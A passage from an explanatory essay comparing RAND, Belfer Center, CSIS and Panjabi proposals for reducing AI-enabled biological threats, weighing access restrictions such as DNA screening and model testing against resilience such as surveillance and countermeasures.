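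RAND's most useful idea may be to combine weak signals. Suppose one person asks an AI model some odd questions, places an order that a DNA supplier turns down, and buys equipment from a third company. Each company sees something that is probably innocent, and only someone who saw all three would worry. RAND therefore wants a central way to share such information. Edward You, who represented the FBI when officials wrote the 2010 screening guidance, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that they did well at listing dangerous sequences but did much less to understand what customers intended. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*, OpenAI is paying for the Nuclear Threat Initiative to build a system for flagging biological threats from AI across borders, which may be a start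 on sharing. But central files on people who have done nothing illegal would raise serious privacy questions, and most of the people in them would be scientists.

The Belfer Center plan is the most ambitious. It argues that blocking attacks and threatening to punish them, the usual kinds of deterrence, are becoming insufficient as more people gain dangerous capabilities. It would add "deterrence by resilience", which means convincing an enemy that an attack would not spread far or bring any strategic advantage. The plan includes the NSBRR and a National Institute for Bioresilience (NIBR), a public-private body with its own computing power and data. NIBR would build advanced biological AI, study threats continuously and speed up countermeasures. It resembles Britain's lab but would depend less on credits from AI companies because it would have its own computers. A trust fund for early warning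 would release money automatically in an emergency, so surveillance would not have to wait for Congress.

The plan would also require developers of the most capable models to test them for biological risks before release and report incidents afterward, and it would limit access to hazardous data. It describes innovation and security as compatible but acknowledges that regulation has costs.

The CSIS working group chose measures that the government could take quickly and cheaply. It wants a White House Office of Biopreparedness with a say over departments' budgets, a restored intelligence unit and a renewed PAHPA. Its AI recommendation, that the White House science office work with developers on safety practices, is milder than Belfer's. The proposed office resembles one Friedrichs once led, which gives him an interest in the proposal, but auditors and commissions without that interest have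 recommended much the same. But Mauroni, in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, sees little or no desire in Congress to change anything in this area.

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, is less concerned with new institutions than with deciding in advance when to act. In 2023 he learned that a strain of bird flu had infected a man in Cambodia and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and the hospital data showed no sign of it. He thinks the White House accord with AI companies lacks anything similar, since it leaves the companies to decide when a risk is serious. He proposes three triggers for AI:

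- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgment. This calls for independent testing of models before release.
- Somebody orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for watermarks and tracing tools.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. This calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers.

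Setting triggers in advance helps because it makes both panic and delay harder to justify. But Panjabi's AI triggers work less well than his bird flu trigger. Officials would struggle to notice an order for an AI-generated sequence unless watermarks or similar tools were already in place, so the second action has to come before its trigger. The other two triggers need numerical thresholds. For example, reasonable officials could disagree about whether the ambiguous results of the 2025 laboratory trial meet the first condition. Someone would have to define each trigger and have the power to declare it met.

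### Restricting access or building resilience

| Plan | AI models and tools | DNA and materials | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Control access to hazardous tools and data | Make materials harder to get | Combine warning signs; prepare in order to deter |
| Belfer Center | Mandatory tests and incident reports | Mandatory screening | National monitoring, the NSBRR and the NIBR |
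| CSIS | Safety practices agreed with developers | Screening for all buyers under US law or funding | Replace BioWatch; restore lost funding |
| Panjabi | Independent tests before release | Wider screening | Act on triggers set in advance |

All four plans would tighten controls on materials, and none relies on a single kind of defense. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) took a different approach but reached a similar mix, putting filters for biological design tools on the same short list as surveillance and attribution. The four plans disagree mainly about how far the state should go in controlling AI models and how much it can expect from resilience.

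This disagreement is partly about who is likely to attack. Access controls are worthwhile against an isolated beginner but nearly useless against a government. Resilience helps against both, and against natural outbreaks, so it is the safer investment for anyone unsure how much AI adds to the danger. It also restricts scientists less. RAND's Steph Guerra accepts that restricting tools and data could slow research, and wants vetted scientists to keep access to the most sensitive datasets.

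Resilience starts to work only after people are infected, a limit its supporters sometimes understate. The National Defense University's *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* makes this objection to relying on surveillance and countermeasures. Even the best detector may miss a new agent at first, and any vaccine takes time to make and distribute. RAND considers a pandemic ten times as deadly as COVID-19, which would kill about 70 million people. A response that prevented 90% of those deaths would still leave 7 million. This is a strong reason to restrict access to the few capabilities that could cause such a pandemic, even if broader restrictions on biology are not justified.

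Resilience also needs steady public funding for decades, whereas a rule on model testing or DNA orders puts much of its cost on companies and can stay in force when priorities in Congress change. According to Friedrichs, every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, and none has been fully funded or carried out. An American strategy based mainly on resilience would depend on the part of biodefense that the country has found hardest to sustain.
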